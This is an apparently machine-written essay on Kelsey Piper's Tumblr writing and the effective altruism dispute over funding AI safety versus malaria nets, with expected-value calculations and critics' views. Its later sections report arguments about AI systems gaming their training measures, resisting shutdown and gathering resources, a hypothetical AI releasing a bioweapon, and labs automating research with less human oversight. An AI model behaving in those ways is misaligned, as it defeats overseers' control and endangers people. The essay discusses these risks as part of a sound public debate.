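# Kelsey Piper's Tumblr defenses of AI risk as an effective altruist cause

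## What was The Unit of Caring, and why did it argue about AI?

The Unit of Caring is a blog by Kelsey Piper on Tumblr, a social network where users share one another's posts and add replies. Piper is an American journalist who came to blogging from effective altruism (EA), a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to find the most effective ways to help others. She wrote mostly about other subjects, including disability, feminism and LGBT politics. But she also answered readers' questions publicly, and around 2016 to 2018 some of them were about AI. Some readers thought effective altruists should fund work on global poverty instead of AI. Others did not believe AI was dangerous.

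### Effective altruism and AI risk

The effective altruism movement's website, in *What are the best ways to help others?*, describes effective altruists as people who "often disagree about what matters most" and lists work ranging from fighting global poverty to reducing catastrophic risks from AI. Members use the term "cause prioritization" for deciding which problems should get the next dollar or hour of work.

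Much of that reasoning relies on expected value, which is the value of each possible outcome multiplied by its probability, then summed. By this measure, a small probability can justify a large effort if enough is at stake. Patrick McKenzie, who led a volunteer project that told Californians where to find COVID-19 vaccines, gave Piper an example in a podcast interview, *Reporting on tech with Kelsey Piper*. In a 2021 memo, he had supposed that the project would save 10,000 lives if it worked. Even a 1 percent chance of that came to 100 lives in expectation (0.01 × 10,000), as many people as were at his wedding, so he argued that the volunteers should drop their other work. He now estimates that the project saved between 2,000 and 8,000 lives.

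An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of permanent, drastic damage to humanity's future. AI risk here means the existential risk from advanced AI systems that do not do what people intend, and AI safety is the research and policy work meant to reduce it. Effective Altruism New Zealand's *AI Safety* gives the usual short argument for working on AI safety. Machines may outperform humans at many or all tasks, which could help solve problems that now look intractable but could also lead to human extinction or permanent disempowerment. If either outcome is even somewhat likely, the expected value of preventing it is enormous.

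The difficulty is with the word "likely". McKenzie could draw on an estimate that 10,000 dose-days of earlier vaccination would save one life. Global health charities have similar figures. *Promoting effective giving and Giving What We Can within EA*, a 2020 guide for EA groups, uses a cost of about $4,000 per life saved. Nobody had a comparable number for AI safety, yet in 2017, according to the *Timeline of AI safety*, the grantmaker Open Philanthropy gave $30 million to OpenAI, then a small nonprofit laboratory, and $3.75 million to MIRI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. At $4,000 per life, the OpenAI grant alone would have saved about 7,500 lives. Anyone in the movement could make that calculation, and defenders of the grant had to answer it with a probability that no one had measured.

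Effective altruists argued about the movement's priorities. The journalist Dylan Matthews published a critique of the movement in 2015, after its EA Global conference, and Scott Alexander replied on his blog, Slate Star Codex. In the first nine days of October 2017, contributors to the EA Forum, the movement's discussion site, posted "The case for reducing existential risk", "Have EA Priorities Changed Over Time?" and "The Hidden Cost of Shifting Away from Poverty". By January 2018 the editors of the EA Newsletter were calling AI safety one of the movement's key cause areas. The careers organisation 80,000 Hours made a larger shift toward AI over a longer period. Its staff write in *How we rank the world's most pressing problems (and why)* that they were confronted by the scale of global poverty in 2009, and that they now think people should focus on AI.

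### From a student project to Vox

Piper studied symbolic systems at Stanford University and, according to the EA Forum's entry on her, founded the student group Stanford Effective Altruism. She also joined Giving What We Can, whose members promise at least 10 percent of their lifetime income to effective charities, and promised 30 percent herself. In December 2015, a fellow blogger mentioned her pledge in Aceso Under Glass' *The Giving What We Can Pledge* and added that Unit of Caring "contributes a fabulous amount to discourse". The post calls her only by her blog's name, so its readers presumably already knew the blog.

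The pledge has some bearing on the dispute over AI because it specifies how much a member gives but not which cause to support. Its wording in 2020 directed the money to whichever organisations "can most effectively use it to improve the lives of others". A member could fund either malaria nets or AI research, so two members who gave the same share of their income could each believe that the other's money was wasted. Piper valued the pledge as a measure of commitment. In *Giving What We Can Pledge thoughts*, which she posted on the EA Forum in January 2017, she argued that a movement growing fastest among people who give away a tenth of their salary was attracting more than vague sympathisers. She added that this growth offered little reassurance about a separate worry, that the "effectiveness" half of the message might become diluted as the movement grew.

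The blog came out of the Stanford group. In a February 2019 podcast interview with 80,000 Hours, *Can journalists still write about important things?*, Piper said that some of the students had the idea of starting Tumblr blogs about EA while discussing outreach. She found the platform more exciting than the others did and stuck with it longer. She thought she had been at it for about five years, which puts the start around 2014. Several years later, she told McKenzie that she had had the blog since she was a teenager. That fits poorly with a college project, and the earlier account is more detailed and closer to the events.

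The plan did not last as outreach in the ordinary sense. Piper realized quite early that there "wasn't a lot of value in preaching" to people who had come to Tumblr for something else, and that she had plenty to contribute to the conversations they were already having. She set out instead to apply EA reasoning consistently to problems her readers cared about, so that they could judge for themselves whether it was any good. Those who liked it might want to know more, and might eventually ask which questions the people who used it thought were most important.

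For some effective altruists in those years, the answer to that last question was AI. This might put off a reader who followed the blog for its posts on disability, because the same style of reasoning, pushed further, led to spending money on machines that nobody had built. Piper had also given such readers a good objection. She described the blog to McKenzie as a running argument with Tumblr's social justice politics from a consequentialist point of view, one that judges actions by their results, and said she did not like activism unless there was "a route by which things get better". A reader could fairly ask how a grant for AI research would make things better.

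After Stanford, Piper led the writing team at Triplebyte, a company that screened and recruited programmers. In the talk *Future Perfect: A year of coverage*, she recalled hearing rumours at the 2018 EA Global conference in San Francisco of a new section at the news site Vox. Dylan Matthews, the journalist who had criticised the movement three years before, was behind it. He told her that he liked her blog and asked whether she wanted the job. She joined Vox in September 2018 and soon published a long article on why AI might threaten humanity, which many in EA came to recommend as an introduction. She told McKenzie that a lot of people at the time asked why she wrote about AI at all. She has since moved to the magazine The Argument, and introduced herself as its journalist on *Why UBI won't save us from AI and what might*, a panel about sharing the wealth that AI may create.

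In the 2019 interview, Piper called global poverty a really important topic and said she would love to write more about it, but her readers were less keen. Her typical Vox article drew 15,000 to 20,000 readers, while a write-up of a development study might draw 2,000. Existential risk, animals and what she called "weird big ideas" did better, and she admitted that knowing this pushed her towards such stories when she had to choose. Critics of the movement's turn to AI could fairly cite that admission. A careful trial of a health programme usually adds a little to what researchers already know, which is harder to make gripping than the end of the world. If a writer committed to poverty work felt this pull, others probably did too, in which case the attention a cause attracts is weak evidence of its importance.

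### How people argue on Tumblr

Two Tumblr features shaped these debates. The ask box lets readers send a blogger questions, often anonymously, and the blogger publishes the question with the answer. Users can also repost, or "reblog", a post on their own blog and add a reply underneath. Others can then reblog the post with that reply and add their own, so a debate becomes a chain of replies across many blogs.

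A columnist can pick the objection she would most like to answer, but a blogger with an open ask box gets questions about whatever is bothering her readers, shaped by their assumptions and temper. She can ignore some questions, so the published ones are still a selection. Her answer has to work for the person who asked and for strangers who later read it without context. Reblogs determine how many strangers see it, so a blogger could start with no followers and gain them by making good arguments, which is why Piper described Tumblr as somewhat meritocratic. Reblogs also exposed her answers to people who "will point out when you're wrong", and she thought this had made her more thoughtful.

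Two of her answers are available outside Tumblr, but both date from 2019, after she had joined Vox, and neither is about AI. The evidence of what she argued about AI therefore comes from what she published under her own name, or said in interviews, from 2018 onward. Those arguments may differ from what she had told Tumblr readers earlier.

One of the two answers survives only in part, quoted in Crooked Faith's *The Unit of Caring and the Ground of Self-Regard* (2019). An anonymous reader had asked whether feeling bad is a useful way to push oneself into doing right. Piper doubted it. She replied that checking one's own reasoning is tricky in the way a puzzle or math problem is, and that she tries to do it in a "stubborn and curious" mood. The blogger who quoted this admired how she could enter into another person's worldview while holding firm on a few ethical points. The blogger was a fan,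 but the other answer supports this description.

That one is complete. The EA Forum's staff reposted it in August 2019, lightly edited and with her permission, as *On "fringe" ideas*. The question came from a reader who was sympathetic to EA but angry at people in it. The reader complained that they called themselves effective altruists and then spent their time on speculative essays, such as on whether wildlife conservation is bad because animals in the wild suffer, and asked how anyone could think that comparable with global development. The complaint that divided the movement was nearly the same, but about AI instead of wild animals.

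Piper began by asking whether an EA movement in the United States of the 1840s would have been abolitionist, and whether one in the 1920s would have supported eugenics. A movement that only pursues what its own society regards as sensible charity will share that society's worst errors, so she wanted EA to have habits that would protect it from them. It should watch for signs that it is doing harm, including signs that only make sense on an unusual view of the world. It should also not throw out people who argue for caring about beings whom most people disregard, even if the argument sounds absurd. The restriction to arguments for caring *more* matters because openness to every strange idea would have let in the eugenicists.

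Piper added the condition that most of the effective altruism movement's effort, at any given time, should go to solid and clearly important work, with some room left for speculation. She said the movement needed "the reality check of being accountable for actual results". In the previous year, donors other than the foundation Good Ventures had given $65 million to the charities rated highest by the evaluator GiveWell, and Piper said she would worry if that figure were small or had stopped growing.

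Piper also did not think that effective altruists should all have to agree on one priority. If people had to leave the movement whenever they decided that something else mattered more, they would have a strong motive never to change their minds. Apart from her general defense of speculative work, she argued that hardly anyone had studied what wild animals' lives are like, and that basic research might change which interventions looked worthwhile ten years later. She understood the anger, given how much good a person could do with the time, but she did not think people could sustain it. Learning how hard it is to get anything right had made it easier for her to be glad that people she considered misguided were at least trying.

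The arguments about changing one's mind and about basic research in a neglected field apply to AI unchanged. The historical examples fit less well, because abolitionists wanted people to care about victims who already existed, whereas the case for AI safety depends on a forecast. Even where the reasoning applies, it supports only giving a speculative cause a place in the movement, alongside a larger and growing effort on concrete problems. A reader could accept all of these arguments and still object to the $30 million for OpenAI.

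## Why fund AI safety when money can save lives from malaria now?

Bednets save lives for far less than the governments of rich countries are willing to pay. Jeff Kaufman, who blogs as jefftk, compared the two in *Why Global Poverty?*, a talk at the 2015 EA Global conference. The US Environmental Protection Agency would accept costs of up to $9.1 million to prevent one death. GiveWell's very rough estimate for bednets was about $2,300 per life, so the same money could save nearly 4,000 people. Deworming tablets bought a year of healthy life for about $75, whereas Britain's National Health Service would pay up to about $50,000 for one. The gap exists because poor countries can't afford measures that rich countries paid for long ago.

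Kaufman's case against AI safety was mainly about feedback. Shoppers can complain about a faulty product or go elsewhere, but people who receive gifts from distant donors usually can't, so a charity can go wrong for years without noticing. Poverty charities can get around this by consulting the people they serve, giving them cash to spend as they like, or running experiments, such as comparing deaths in villages with and without bed nets. Kaufman saw no equivalent for AI. He warned that "everything will still seem like it's going well" even if the work is useless, since a researcher might prove a theorem that a safe machine supposedly needs, win the respect of mathematicians, and never learn that the theorem was irrelevant.

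### The suspicion about computer scientists

Dylan Matthews attended the same conference, at Google's offices in Mountain View. His Vox critique, *I spent a weekend at Google talking with nerds about charity* (2015), also questioned the movement's motives. He credited the movement with saving lives and taking factory farming seriously. But he found it very white, very male and full of tech workers, and he thought its priorities increasingly reflected its members' class position. He wrote that computer science majors had convinced each other that the way to save the world was computer science research. Several attendees told him that global poverty was a "rounding error" by comparison.

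Robert Wiblin of 80,000 Hours replied in *No, CS majors didn't delude themselves* (2015) that the first people to worry were mostly mathematicians, philosophers and interdisciplinary researchers, and that computer scientists had been relatively resistant. He added that the belief did not flatter those who held it early on, since most of them saw no clear solution and thought themselves unqualified to look for one, and nearly all had previously expected to do good in some other cause. He also pointed out that a critic who dismisses worried experts as self-interested and worried outsiders as ignorant has left no one whose judgment could count against his view. Piper said in Wiblin and Harris's 2019 interview for the 80,000 Hours podcast that, in polls, people in Silicon Valley were less worried about AI than the general public.

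This is a good answer to the charge of self-interest, although much of it is Wiblin's testimony about people he knew. It is a weaker answer to the worry that a small group with similar training shares the same blind spots. In *Optimism, AI risk, and EA blind spots*, a donor to the Against Malaria Foundation offers a better version of that worry, describing a bias that people can have without profiting from it. Ambitious professionals have a lot to gain from long shots and can usually find another good job if one fails. They learn never to call a problem insurmountable, and they may carry that habit into charity, where it does not belong.

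### What Piper told a reader who was angry about fringe causes

"On 'fringe' ideas", Piper's reply to a reader angry about essays on wild animal suffering, first appeared on her Tumblr, The Unit of Caring, since the EA Forum's copy links to the original there. The essay is about animals, but it has two conflicting implications for AI.

Piper wanted people to consider arguments for extending concern to beings whom most people disregard. This principle helps the case for AI safety where that case depends on future people, since most people disregard them too. They cannot vote or donate, and Kaufman himself suspected that governments discount their interests. But the principle concerns who matters, so it does not support the factual claims that advanced AI might kill everyone or that research could prevent it. A reader can care a great deal about future generations and still reject both claims.

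Her list of warning signs is less helpful to the AI cause. She wrote that a movement should worry if the people it helps are unhappy, or if something systematically prevents it from hearing from them. AI safety inherently has the second problem. If the research works, its beneficiaries will never know what it prevented, and most of them have not been born. This is also Kaufman's complaint about feedback, although Piper was giving general advice and did not apply it to AI.

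### Multiplying by enormous numbers

Some of the people Matthews met argued that even a tiny chance of success justified AI safety work, because so many people might live in the future. According to figures from his article reprinted by Boing Boing (2015), about 108 billion people have lived so far. If humanity lasts another 50 million years on current trends, the total will be about 3 quadrillion, and everyone alive in or before 2015 will make up 0.0036 percent of it. Nick Bostrom, the Oxford philosopher who popularised the concept of existential risk, estimates that the future could contain 10⁵⁴ years of human life, or 10⁵² lives of 100 years each, if people learn to travel between stars and emulate human brains in computers.

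Bostrom then supposes that this estimate has only a 1 percent chance of being right, and that some project reduces the risk of extinction by one billionth of one billionth of a percentage point, which is 10⁻²⁰. The expected number of lives saved is

10⁵² × 0.01 × 10⁻²⁰ = 10³⁰.

Bostrom himself puts the result at a hundred billion times a billion lives, or 10²⁰. The two answers differ by a factor of ten billion but lead to the same conclusion, which should make readers wary of the method.

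Matthews had two objections. One was a story about a wizard, which *My expected value is bigger than yours* (Ball, 2021) excerpts. The wizard announces that humanity will die out unless you give him $10 for a spell. You think he is almost certainly lying, but with enough future lives at stake, the expected value still favours paying. Philosophers call this problem Pascal's mugging. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded MIRI, originally posed it as an unsolved puzzle about expected value, not as advice to pay.

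The other objection was that nobody can estimate probabilities this small. Giving $1,000 to MIRI might cut the risk of extinction by 10⁻¹⁷ and save 10³⁵ lives in expectation, or the reduction might be dozens of orders of magnitude smaller and save a negligible fraction of one life. Matthews did not believe that anyone understood AI well enough to know which.

Scott Alexander replied in *Stop Adding Zeroes* (2015) that we can tell the two numbers apart, because the smaller one, which he counted as 10⁻⁶⁶, is not a believable probability for anything. He described a researcher who is about to switch on a dangerous AI. In the same second, a tornado lifts the researcher into the air, a meteorite hits him and terrorists blow up the building he lands on. A newspaper then reports that Trump and Sanders have tied in the presidential election and that the researcher has won the Powerball lottery for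 the second week running. Multiplying rough odds for these events gives 10⁻⁶⁵, so anyone who puts the chance that a donation helps at 10⁻⁶⁶ must think this story is ten times more likely.

Alexander thought invented numbers could be useful if they were believable. In an example he took from 80,000 Hours, a typical doctor adds about four years of healthy life to patients per year of work, while donating a tenth of a doctor's salary could buy about 300. Donating would still do more good even if the estimate for doctors were fifty times too low. He also noted that the yearly chance of a giant asteroid strike is known fairly well and is far above 10⁻⁶⁶, so a critic who rejects the argument about AI by assigning a much smaller probability must still answer the same argument about asteroids.

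Alexander was right to reject 10⁻⁶⁶, because not knowing whether a probability is large or small is no reason to assume that it is tiny. But ruling out an absurdly low number does not establish any particular higher one, and with 10⁵² lives at stake, almost any believable probability is enough to favour AI safety. A sceptic would do better to question the 10⁵² than the probability. Alexander also said that the AI risk movement generally did not rely on this argument, and one can compare AI safety with malaria nets without it.

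### A worked example with only living people

The following calculation is an illustration, not an estimate of what any real grant achieves. Quillette's *How Effective Altruism Lost Its Way* (2023) reported GiveWell's estimate that $5,000 given to the Malaria Consortium could save a life. The calculation assumes that a donor has $1 million and includes only the roughly 8 billion people now alive.

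- Lives saved from malaria: $1,000,000 ÷ $5,000 = 200
- Reduction in extinction risk that saves as many: 200 ÷ 8,000,000,000 = 0.000000025, or 2.5 in 100 million

If the money reduces the chance of extinction by more than that threshold, AI safety saves more lives in expectation, even if future generations count for nothing. The threshold is inversely proportional to GiveWell's cost per life saved, so it would fall by half at $10,000 a life. At $5,000 a life, the threshold for the $30 million that Open Philanthropy gave OpenAI in 2017 is 7.5 in 10 million.

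These probabilities are small, but far larger than the wizard's. A volunteer on a US presidential campaign has perhaps a 1 in 10 million chance of changing the result, and few people think that makes volunteering irrational. To meet the threshold, $1 million must remove 1 part in 4 million of the extinction risk from AI if that risk is 10 percent, or 1 part in 400,000 if it is 1 percent.

The calculation gives the reduction in extinction risk that a grant must achieve to match malaria funding, but it contains no evidence that a grant can achieve it, so AI safety is not as clear a winner as it can sound. GiveWell's estimate could be wrong by a factor of two or three, while an estimate for an AI grant could be wrong by a factor of a thousand, and the grant could even increase the risk. In 2015, Matthews wrote that the obvious way to work on the problem was more AI research, which might itself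 bring the disaster closer. A $1 million grant that raises the chance of extinction by 2.5 in 100 million causes 200 deaths in expectation, in addition to the 200 malaria deaths that the money could have prevented.

### How the critics changed their minds

Kaufman returned to his talk seven years later, in *Revisiting "Why Global Poverty"* (2022). He explained that his complaint about feedback had been aimed mainly at MIRI's mathematical approach. The paper "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" came out about a year after the talk and greatly influenced the field. When he interviewed one of its co-authors, he liked the emphasis on testing ideas by experiment. He also thought he had overlooked in 2015 that when nobody knows which projects would reduce a risk, finding out is itself valuable work. Others had since done some of that work.

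Yet he did not tell donors to switch from poverty to existential risk. The good projects he knew of were short of people, and more money would not have helped them much. For someone choosing a career, he thought existential risk would probably be the better choice, depending on personal fit. So a cause can be more important than malaria and still be a worse use of the next dollar. His advice depended on how much funding was available in 2022 and could change with it.

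Matthews changed his mind sooner, and by February 2019 he had said publicly that he took the threat seriously. Wiblin asked Piper whether she had persuaded him at the office. She thought her long Vox article was part of it, but that he had never been as sceptical as he sounded in public. He already accepted that many problems deserve some resources, but he still needed a clear account of the worry and of why money would be useful now. It was new to him that AI systems already failed in visible ways, and that more powerful systems built with the same techniques could fail on a larger scale. Piper thought a hard takeoff (a very fast jump from roughly human-level AI to AI far beyond human ability) was quite likely, but she did not want the case to depend on it.

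Piper also believed that private donors matter most where governments will not act. She thought Congress might spend more on American poverty, and perhaps on international aid, but she did not expect it to do much about factory farming, and she feared that government work on AI risk could feed an arms race. She also valued work against malaria, and said she would not give up Bill Gates's work on it, which had saved millions of lives, for a fairer distribution of wealth that saved fewer. Her argument about governments now favours AI safety less than it did, because several countries have AI safety institutes, while GiveWell says that cuts to foreign aid in 2025 left greater needs than a year earlier.

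In 2026 Matthews went further, writing in *The AI people have been right a lot* that it was "extremely, extremely obvious" he had been wrong in 2015. He had met Chris Olah, Amanda Askell and Buck Shlegeris at that conference. Olah later helped found the AI company Anthropic, Askell came to shape the character of its model Claude, and Shlegeris founded the safety group Redwood Research. Matthews thought his mistake was dismissing the possibility that AI would matter enormously, not failing to share their exact views, which differed anyway. He had trusted that mainstream scientists, insurers and banks would be preparing if the danger were real, and they turned out to be poor forecasters.

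Matthews joined Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy) in December 2025 and makes grants on economic growth, according to its staff page. Readers may give his change of mind slightly less weight because of this job, but his views on AI had shifted years before he took it. More importantly, a correct forecast about AI's importance does not show that safety grants did more good than bednets would have.

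A commenter named Henry made this objection in the EA Forum discussion of Matthews's post. Henry, a long-standing sceptic of AI safety, doubted that the movement had changed much. He argued that companies need reliable products and would have studied their models anyway, and that films had made the idea of dangerous machines familiar decades ago. Others replied with examples, including better-staffed government institutes, independent testing groups and Redwood's research on controlling AI systems that might misbehave. Another commenter pointed out that these are all intermediate steps, and that Henry had asked whether such steps reduce the risk. One participant suggested that early safety advocates may have helped start the race between AI companies through their part in the beginnings of DeepMind and OpenAI. If so, the 2017 grant to OpenAI might fail the test in the worked example because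 it increased the risk.

A 10 percent chance that AI kills everyone within a few years would lower the expected benefit of a malaria net by only about a tenth. Somebody also argued that such a risk makes nets much less valuable, and a child saved from malaria does need decades of life to get the full benefit. But the case for nets fails only if catastrophe is close to certain, and a safety grant would then need a very good plan to succeed.

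### Objections to the arithmetic

David Thorstad, a philosopher at Vanderbilt University, disputes the enormous numbers. In *Evidence, uncertainty, and existential risk*, an interview on the podcast Bio(un)ethical, he lists population dynamics among the reasons people overestimate the case for reducing existential risk. Bostrom's 10⁵² is roughly how many lives the future could support, but people may not choose to have that many descendants, since birth rates have tended to fall as countries grow richer.

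A related objection is that a high estimate of extinction risk does not strengthen the case for reducing it if the risk persists. Suppose that every century is worth the same amount, *v*, and carries the same chance of extinction, *r*. The expected value of the future is then *v*(1 − *r*)/*r*. If a project removes a fraction *f* of this century's risk, the chance of surviving the century rises by *fr*. Survival is worth *v*/*r*, so the gain is *fr* × *v*/*r* = *fv*, which does not depend on *r*. Even eliminating this century's risk is worth only one century, because the next one is just as dangerous. Defenders of AI safety can reply that the danger may be temporary, and that a civilisation that survives the arrival of advanced AI might be safe for a very long time. Reducing the risk would then be worth far more, but this is a further forecast that needs its own evidence. Neither objection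 affects the worked example, which leaves out future people.

Contractualism gives a reason to prefer malaria nets even when the AI grant would save the same expected number of lives. On this view of ethics, an act must be justifiable to each person it affects, and many small benefits to different people do not add up to outweigh a large benefit to one. Where the Against Malaria Foundation works, malaria typically kills fewer than 0.3 percent of people a year, and a net lasts about two years, so a net can reduce an average person's risk of death by at most about 0.6 percentage points. At its break-even point, the $1 million AI grant reduces each living person's risk by 0.0000025 percentage points, which is about 240,000 times smaller. Someone without a net therefore has a much stronger claim to help.

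The reply is to compare whole programmes instead of single grants. If enough funding could reduce the risk of extinction by more than one percentage point, everyone alive would gain more than the average person gains from a net. But some people, such as those with weak immune systems, gain more than average from protection against malaria, so the contractualist can still point to individuals with stronger claims. Many effective altruists reject contractualism anyway, because refusing to add up benefits can mean saving fewer lives.

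### Where the money goes

The trade-off is smaller for the movement as a whole than for a single donor. Kaufman thought the advocates of AI safety were mistaken, but he argued in *Pluralism in Effective Altruism* (2015) that most donations to AI safety were new money, because without EA most of these advocates would have spent it on themselves. He added that far more people had joined the movement and increased their giving to poverty charities than had switched from Oxfam to MIRI. This is plausible for individuals, but it doesn't apply to a foundation that has already decided to give its money away, because its AI grants use funds that could have bought malaria nets.

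Coefficient Giving, the largest such funder, still pays for both. It has increased its support for GiveWell's recommendations and set aside $175 million for them in 2026, according to GiveWell. At $5,000 a life, that would save 35,000 people. The sum is also about five times what Coefficient Giving gave OpenAI and MIRI together in 2017, though this comparison doesn't show how much it now gives to AI safety. Its *2025 Letter from the CEO* discusses the pace of AI progress, and links to a $120 million fund for abundance and growth and to a programme on economic growth in poorer countries.

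A much larger sum may come from the AI industry itself. Anthropic's seven co-founders have pledged to give away 80 percent of their wealth. One participant in the Forum discussion valued that pledge at about $37.8 billion, nearly ten times everything Coefficient Giving had ever disbursed. The commenter expected a substantial share to go to causes other than AI, because many of the likely donors at the company had signed the Giving What We Can pledge before they focused on AI. The money is uncertain because it depends on Anthropic's value.

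## Is the danger from AI real enough to work on?

Tumblr users were arguing about AI safety by October 2014, though mostly about whether its researchers got anything done. Slate Star Codex's *Tumblr on MIRI* (2014) reprints much of the exchange. A user called su3su2u1, who had a physics PhD and worked in machine learning, complained that almost every effective altruist they knew gave money to MIRI, which had only ever produced six peer-reviewed papers and 13 conference presentations. Scott Alexander replied that MIRI had concentrated on publicity until recently, had done it well, and had only just turned to mathematics. He asked his commenters not to debate whether dangerous AI was likely, and sent anyone who wanted to do so to another website.

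Piper took on the question that Alexander had set aside, mainly in her Vox article of 21 December 2018, *The case for taking AI seriously as a threat to humanity*, which the blog TheWAY (2018) reposted in full. Her editor began the piece by listing about ten questions of his own, such as whether people could just turn the AI off. Piper thought a smart reader who had heard only that effective altruists worried about AI would ask the same questions. She answered nine in the finished article.

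### A Silicon Valley fantasy?

Piper told 80,000 Hours that people often dismissed AI risk as Silicon Valley deciding that it would either save or destroy the world. She had written in *Why Elon Musk fears artificial intelligence* (2018), seven weeks before the long article, that the risk was not "just a weird worry" of Musk's.

Piper answered mainly by citing the history of the concern. Alan Turing expected thinking machines to surpass people quickly and eventually take control. I. J. Good, who worked with Turing, wrote in 1965 that human survival depended on building an ultraintelligent machine early. Shortly before he died in 2009, he suspected that "survival" should have been "extinction", because international competition would keep anyone from stopping. Piper also pointed to university researchers such as Stuart Russell at Berkeley and Nick Bostrom at Oxford.

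Rich technologists did not invent the worry, but it could still be mistaken. Turing and Good were speculating about machines that nobody could yet examine. Piper also relied too heavily on expert opinion when she wrote that most AI experts consider AI a much larger extinction risk than climate change. Her support was the view of people who study existential risks, a different and much smaller group. Effective altruists also disagreed about the cause. In *Why Altruists Should Perhaps Not Prioritize Artificial Intelligence*, published three months before Piper's article, Vinding (2018) responded paragraph by paragraph to another altruist's case for it.

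Piper observed that Silicon Valley worried less than the general public, which would be harder to say of the leading AI companies now. In September 2026 Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and declared that almost everyone there and at OpenAI saw a decent chance of AI killing us all by the end of the decade. Merchant (2026) reported the resignation in *The politics and possibilities of 'AI could kill us all'* but rejected the prediction. He thinks what the technology companies are already doing is bad enough without it.

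### From gamed scores to catastrophe

Piper's own case starts with how researchers train AI. They used to program in what they knew, such as rules of thumb about chess. Now they usually choose a measure of success and let the system learn whatever raises it. A system can score well on that measure without doing what the researchers want. The Vox article takes examples from a list by Victoria Krakovna, a researcher at DeepMind. Researchers who wanted simulated creatures to jump measured how far their feet rose above the ground, and got tall poles that did flips. A program playing the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge raised its score by exploiting a bug that made a key reappear. Another program triggered a glitch worth almost a million points, and its researchers could not explain why.

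In all of these cases, training raised the score. A more capable system would therefore not automatically behave better, and might find more ways like these to raise it. Piper then cited the computer scientist Steve Omohundro's argument that almost any goal gives a system reason to gather resources and resist shutdown. A chess program with more computing power can consider more moves, and one that prevents its shutdown can finish the game. Nobody has to program in either behaviour. In her most extreme example, a system that is trying to estimate a number with high confidence releases a biological weapon to get people out of the way, because it could be more confident if it had all the world's computers.

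Piper liked this argument partly because it started from things readers could already see. "Scaling them up will mean scaling up the failure modes", she told 80,000 Hours. It also let her treat biased algorithms as part of the same problem instead of a distraction from it. Her example of software that predicts reoffending fits loosely, because such software reproduces a bias in its data, whereas the Atari program exploited a loophole. But she said people's fear that a self-driving car might run over their grandmother was a different sort of problem, and that it would be misleading to take advantage of it.

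The best objection to her argument concerns the word "goal". Maciej Cegłowski, a programmer and critic of the idea of superintelligence, had complained that arguments for AI safety often use one word in two senses. MIRI's *Response to Cegłowski on superintelligence* (2017) concedes this about "a lot of low-grade futurism" but not about the best arguments, whose terms it calls vague rather than ambiguous. Piper's argument is still open to the charge. The "goal" of the simulated creatures was a number that researchers calculated during training. Training kept whichever bodies scored well, and the creatures did not plan to be tall. The system with the biological weapon has a goal in a much stronger sense, since it makes long plans for a single aim and acts on them in the world. Examples like the simulated creatures, however many there are, do not show that training will produce a system with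 that kind of goal.

Dylan Matthews had raised a version of this doubt in 2015. According to *A response to Matthews on AI risk*, he asked whether AI might work only as a tool and not as an agent. Piper now gives the point more weight than she did in 2018, when her own article took it for granted that AIs have goals. In *If someone builds it, will everyone die?*, published in The Argument in 2025, she reviewed *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, by MIRI's founder Eliezer Yudkowsky and its president Nate Soares. She complained that they barely argue for one of their premises, that nobody can soon build a superintelligent system without giving it long-term goals. She thought most of the intelligent disagreement was about this premise, because people who aren't worried usually imagine "a much better version of ChatGPT", not a hostile machine that humans outwit.

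Defenders can answer that companies are trying to build agents anyway, which is a better argument than extrapolating from Atari. Piper noted in the same review that companies want "AI employees" who can do whatever human employees do, and that even answering a question can require a system to plan its research and recover from errors. *The simple case for AI catastrophe in four steps*, from February 2026, also treats the companies' intentions as a separate premise. The companies are spending enormous sums on systems meant to beat people at nearly all economically and militarily relevant tasks, and their engineers can only grow and shape such systems and hope the shaping holds.

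By 2025 Piper could also cite more serious failures than glitches in games. In her review she mentioned chatbots that had discouraged suicidal young people from seeking help, which no company had wanted. She argued that the same training methods could give no better assurance about how a far more powerful system would behave. But she also pointed out that training does succeed at some things, such as getting an AI to answer 2+2 correctly every time. She did not know whether making an AI want the right things was a much harder problem, and she was as uncertain after reading the book as before.

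Even people who accept that the failures are growing disagree about where they lead. In 2026, AI carried out a large-scale cyberattack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts open-source AI models. The computer scientist Cal Newport, in *Superintelligence is a fairy tale but chasing it can still cause harm*, called the conduct behind the attack negligent but took the attack as a sign of "more cyber mayhem than catastrophic risk". The security researcher Nicholas Carlini, in *Machines of ruthless efficiency*, puts extinction on the same spectrum as the harms people already fear from AI, only with smarter models. Everything that has happened so far fits both forecasts, because a world heading for catastrophe would go through the mayhem first.

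### Does it need a hard takeoff?

Piper told Wiblin in 2019 that hard takeoff was quite likely. Her reason was probably recursive self-improvement, which she had described in the Vox article. An AI that was worse than people at everything except building AI systems could build a better engineer, which would build a better one still, and AI might soon be far ahead of us. She added that machine learning engineers joked about how much of their own work, such as tedious parameter tuning, they could automate.

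Whether this produces a hard takeoff depends on how quickly the problems get harder. Suppose a lab needs 12 months to build the next generation of AI, and each generation doubles the speed of research. If every generation takes the same amount of work, the later ones need 6 months, 3 months and so on, and the entire infinite series fits into two years. If every generation takes twice as much work as the one before, the extra speed only offsets the extra work, and each generation still needs 12 months.

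Piper did not want to rest her case on hard takeoff. Some readers found the argument for it complicated or sketchy, and a powerful system with the wrong goal is dangerous however slowly it arrives. Wiblin had grown less convinced of hard takeoff, and said this changed how he would approach the work more than whether he was worried. But the danger partly depends on the speed of takeoff. If capabilities grow slowly, people can see intermediate failures and correct them, as sceptics about catastrophe expect. A slow takeoff therefore weakens the argument from present failures, though it doesn't refute it.

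In *The Goodhart Singularity*, Reed (2026) accepts that AI systems are starting to build themselves but argues that automating AI research will not be enough for superintelligence. The title refers to Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being good once people aim at it. If automated researchers learn to game their own benchmarks, the fault that makes AI dangerous in Piper's account might also slow its development.

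Piper sounds more cautious about the speed of AI takeoff than she did in 2019. She called the idea that a laboratory might stumble into superintelligence overnight the weakest part of Yudkowsky and Soares's argument. But she was judging their reasoning, and a hard takeoff need not happen overnight, so she may not have changed her own estimate. She still worries about self-improvement. Piper (2026), in *Losing control of AI is actually the plan*, warned that OpenAI and Anthropic plan to hand as much of their research as possible to AI over the next two years, leaving people with less and less oversight of it.

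### Couldn't we switch it off?

Many sceptics trusted in some kind of safeguard. Michael Shermer, the publisher of Skeptic magazine, wrote in Scientific American that AI was developing gradually enough to leave plenty of time for fail-safe systems. He also quoted the writer Michael Chorost, who thought any machine with wants would have to reckon with humans punishing it for bad behaviour.

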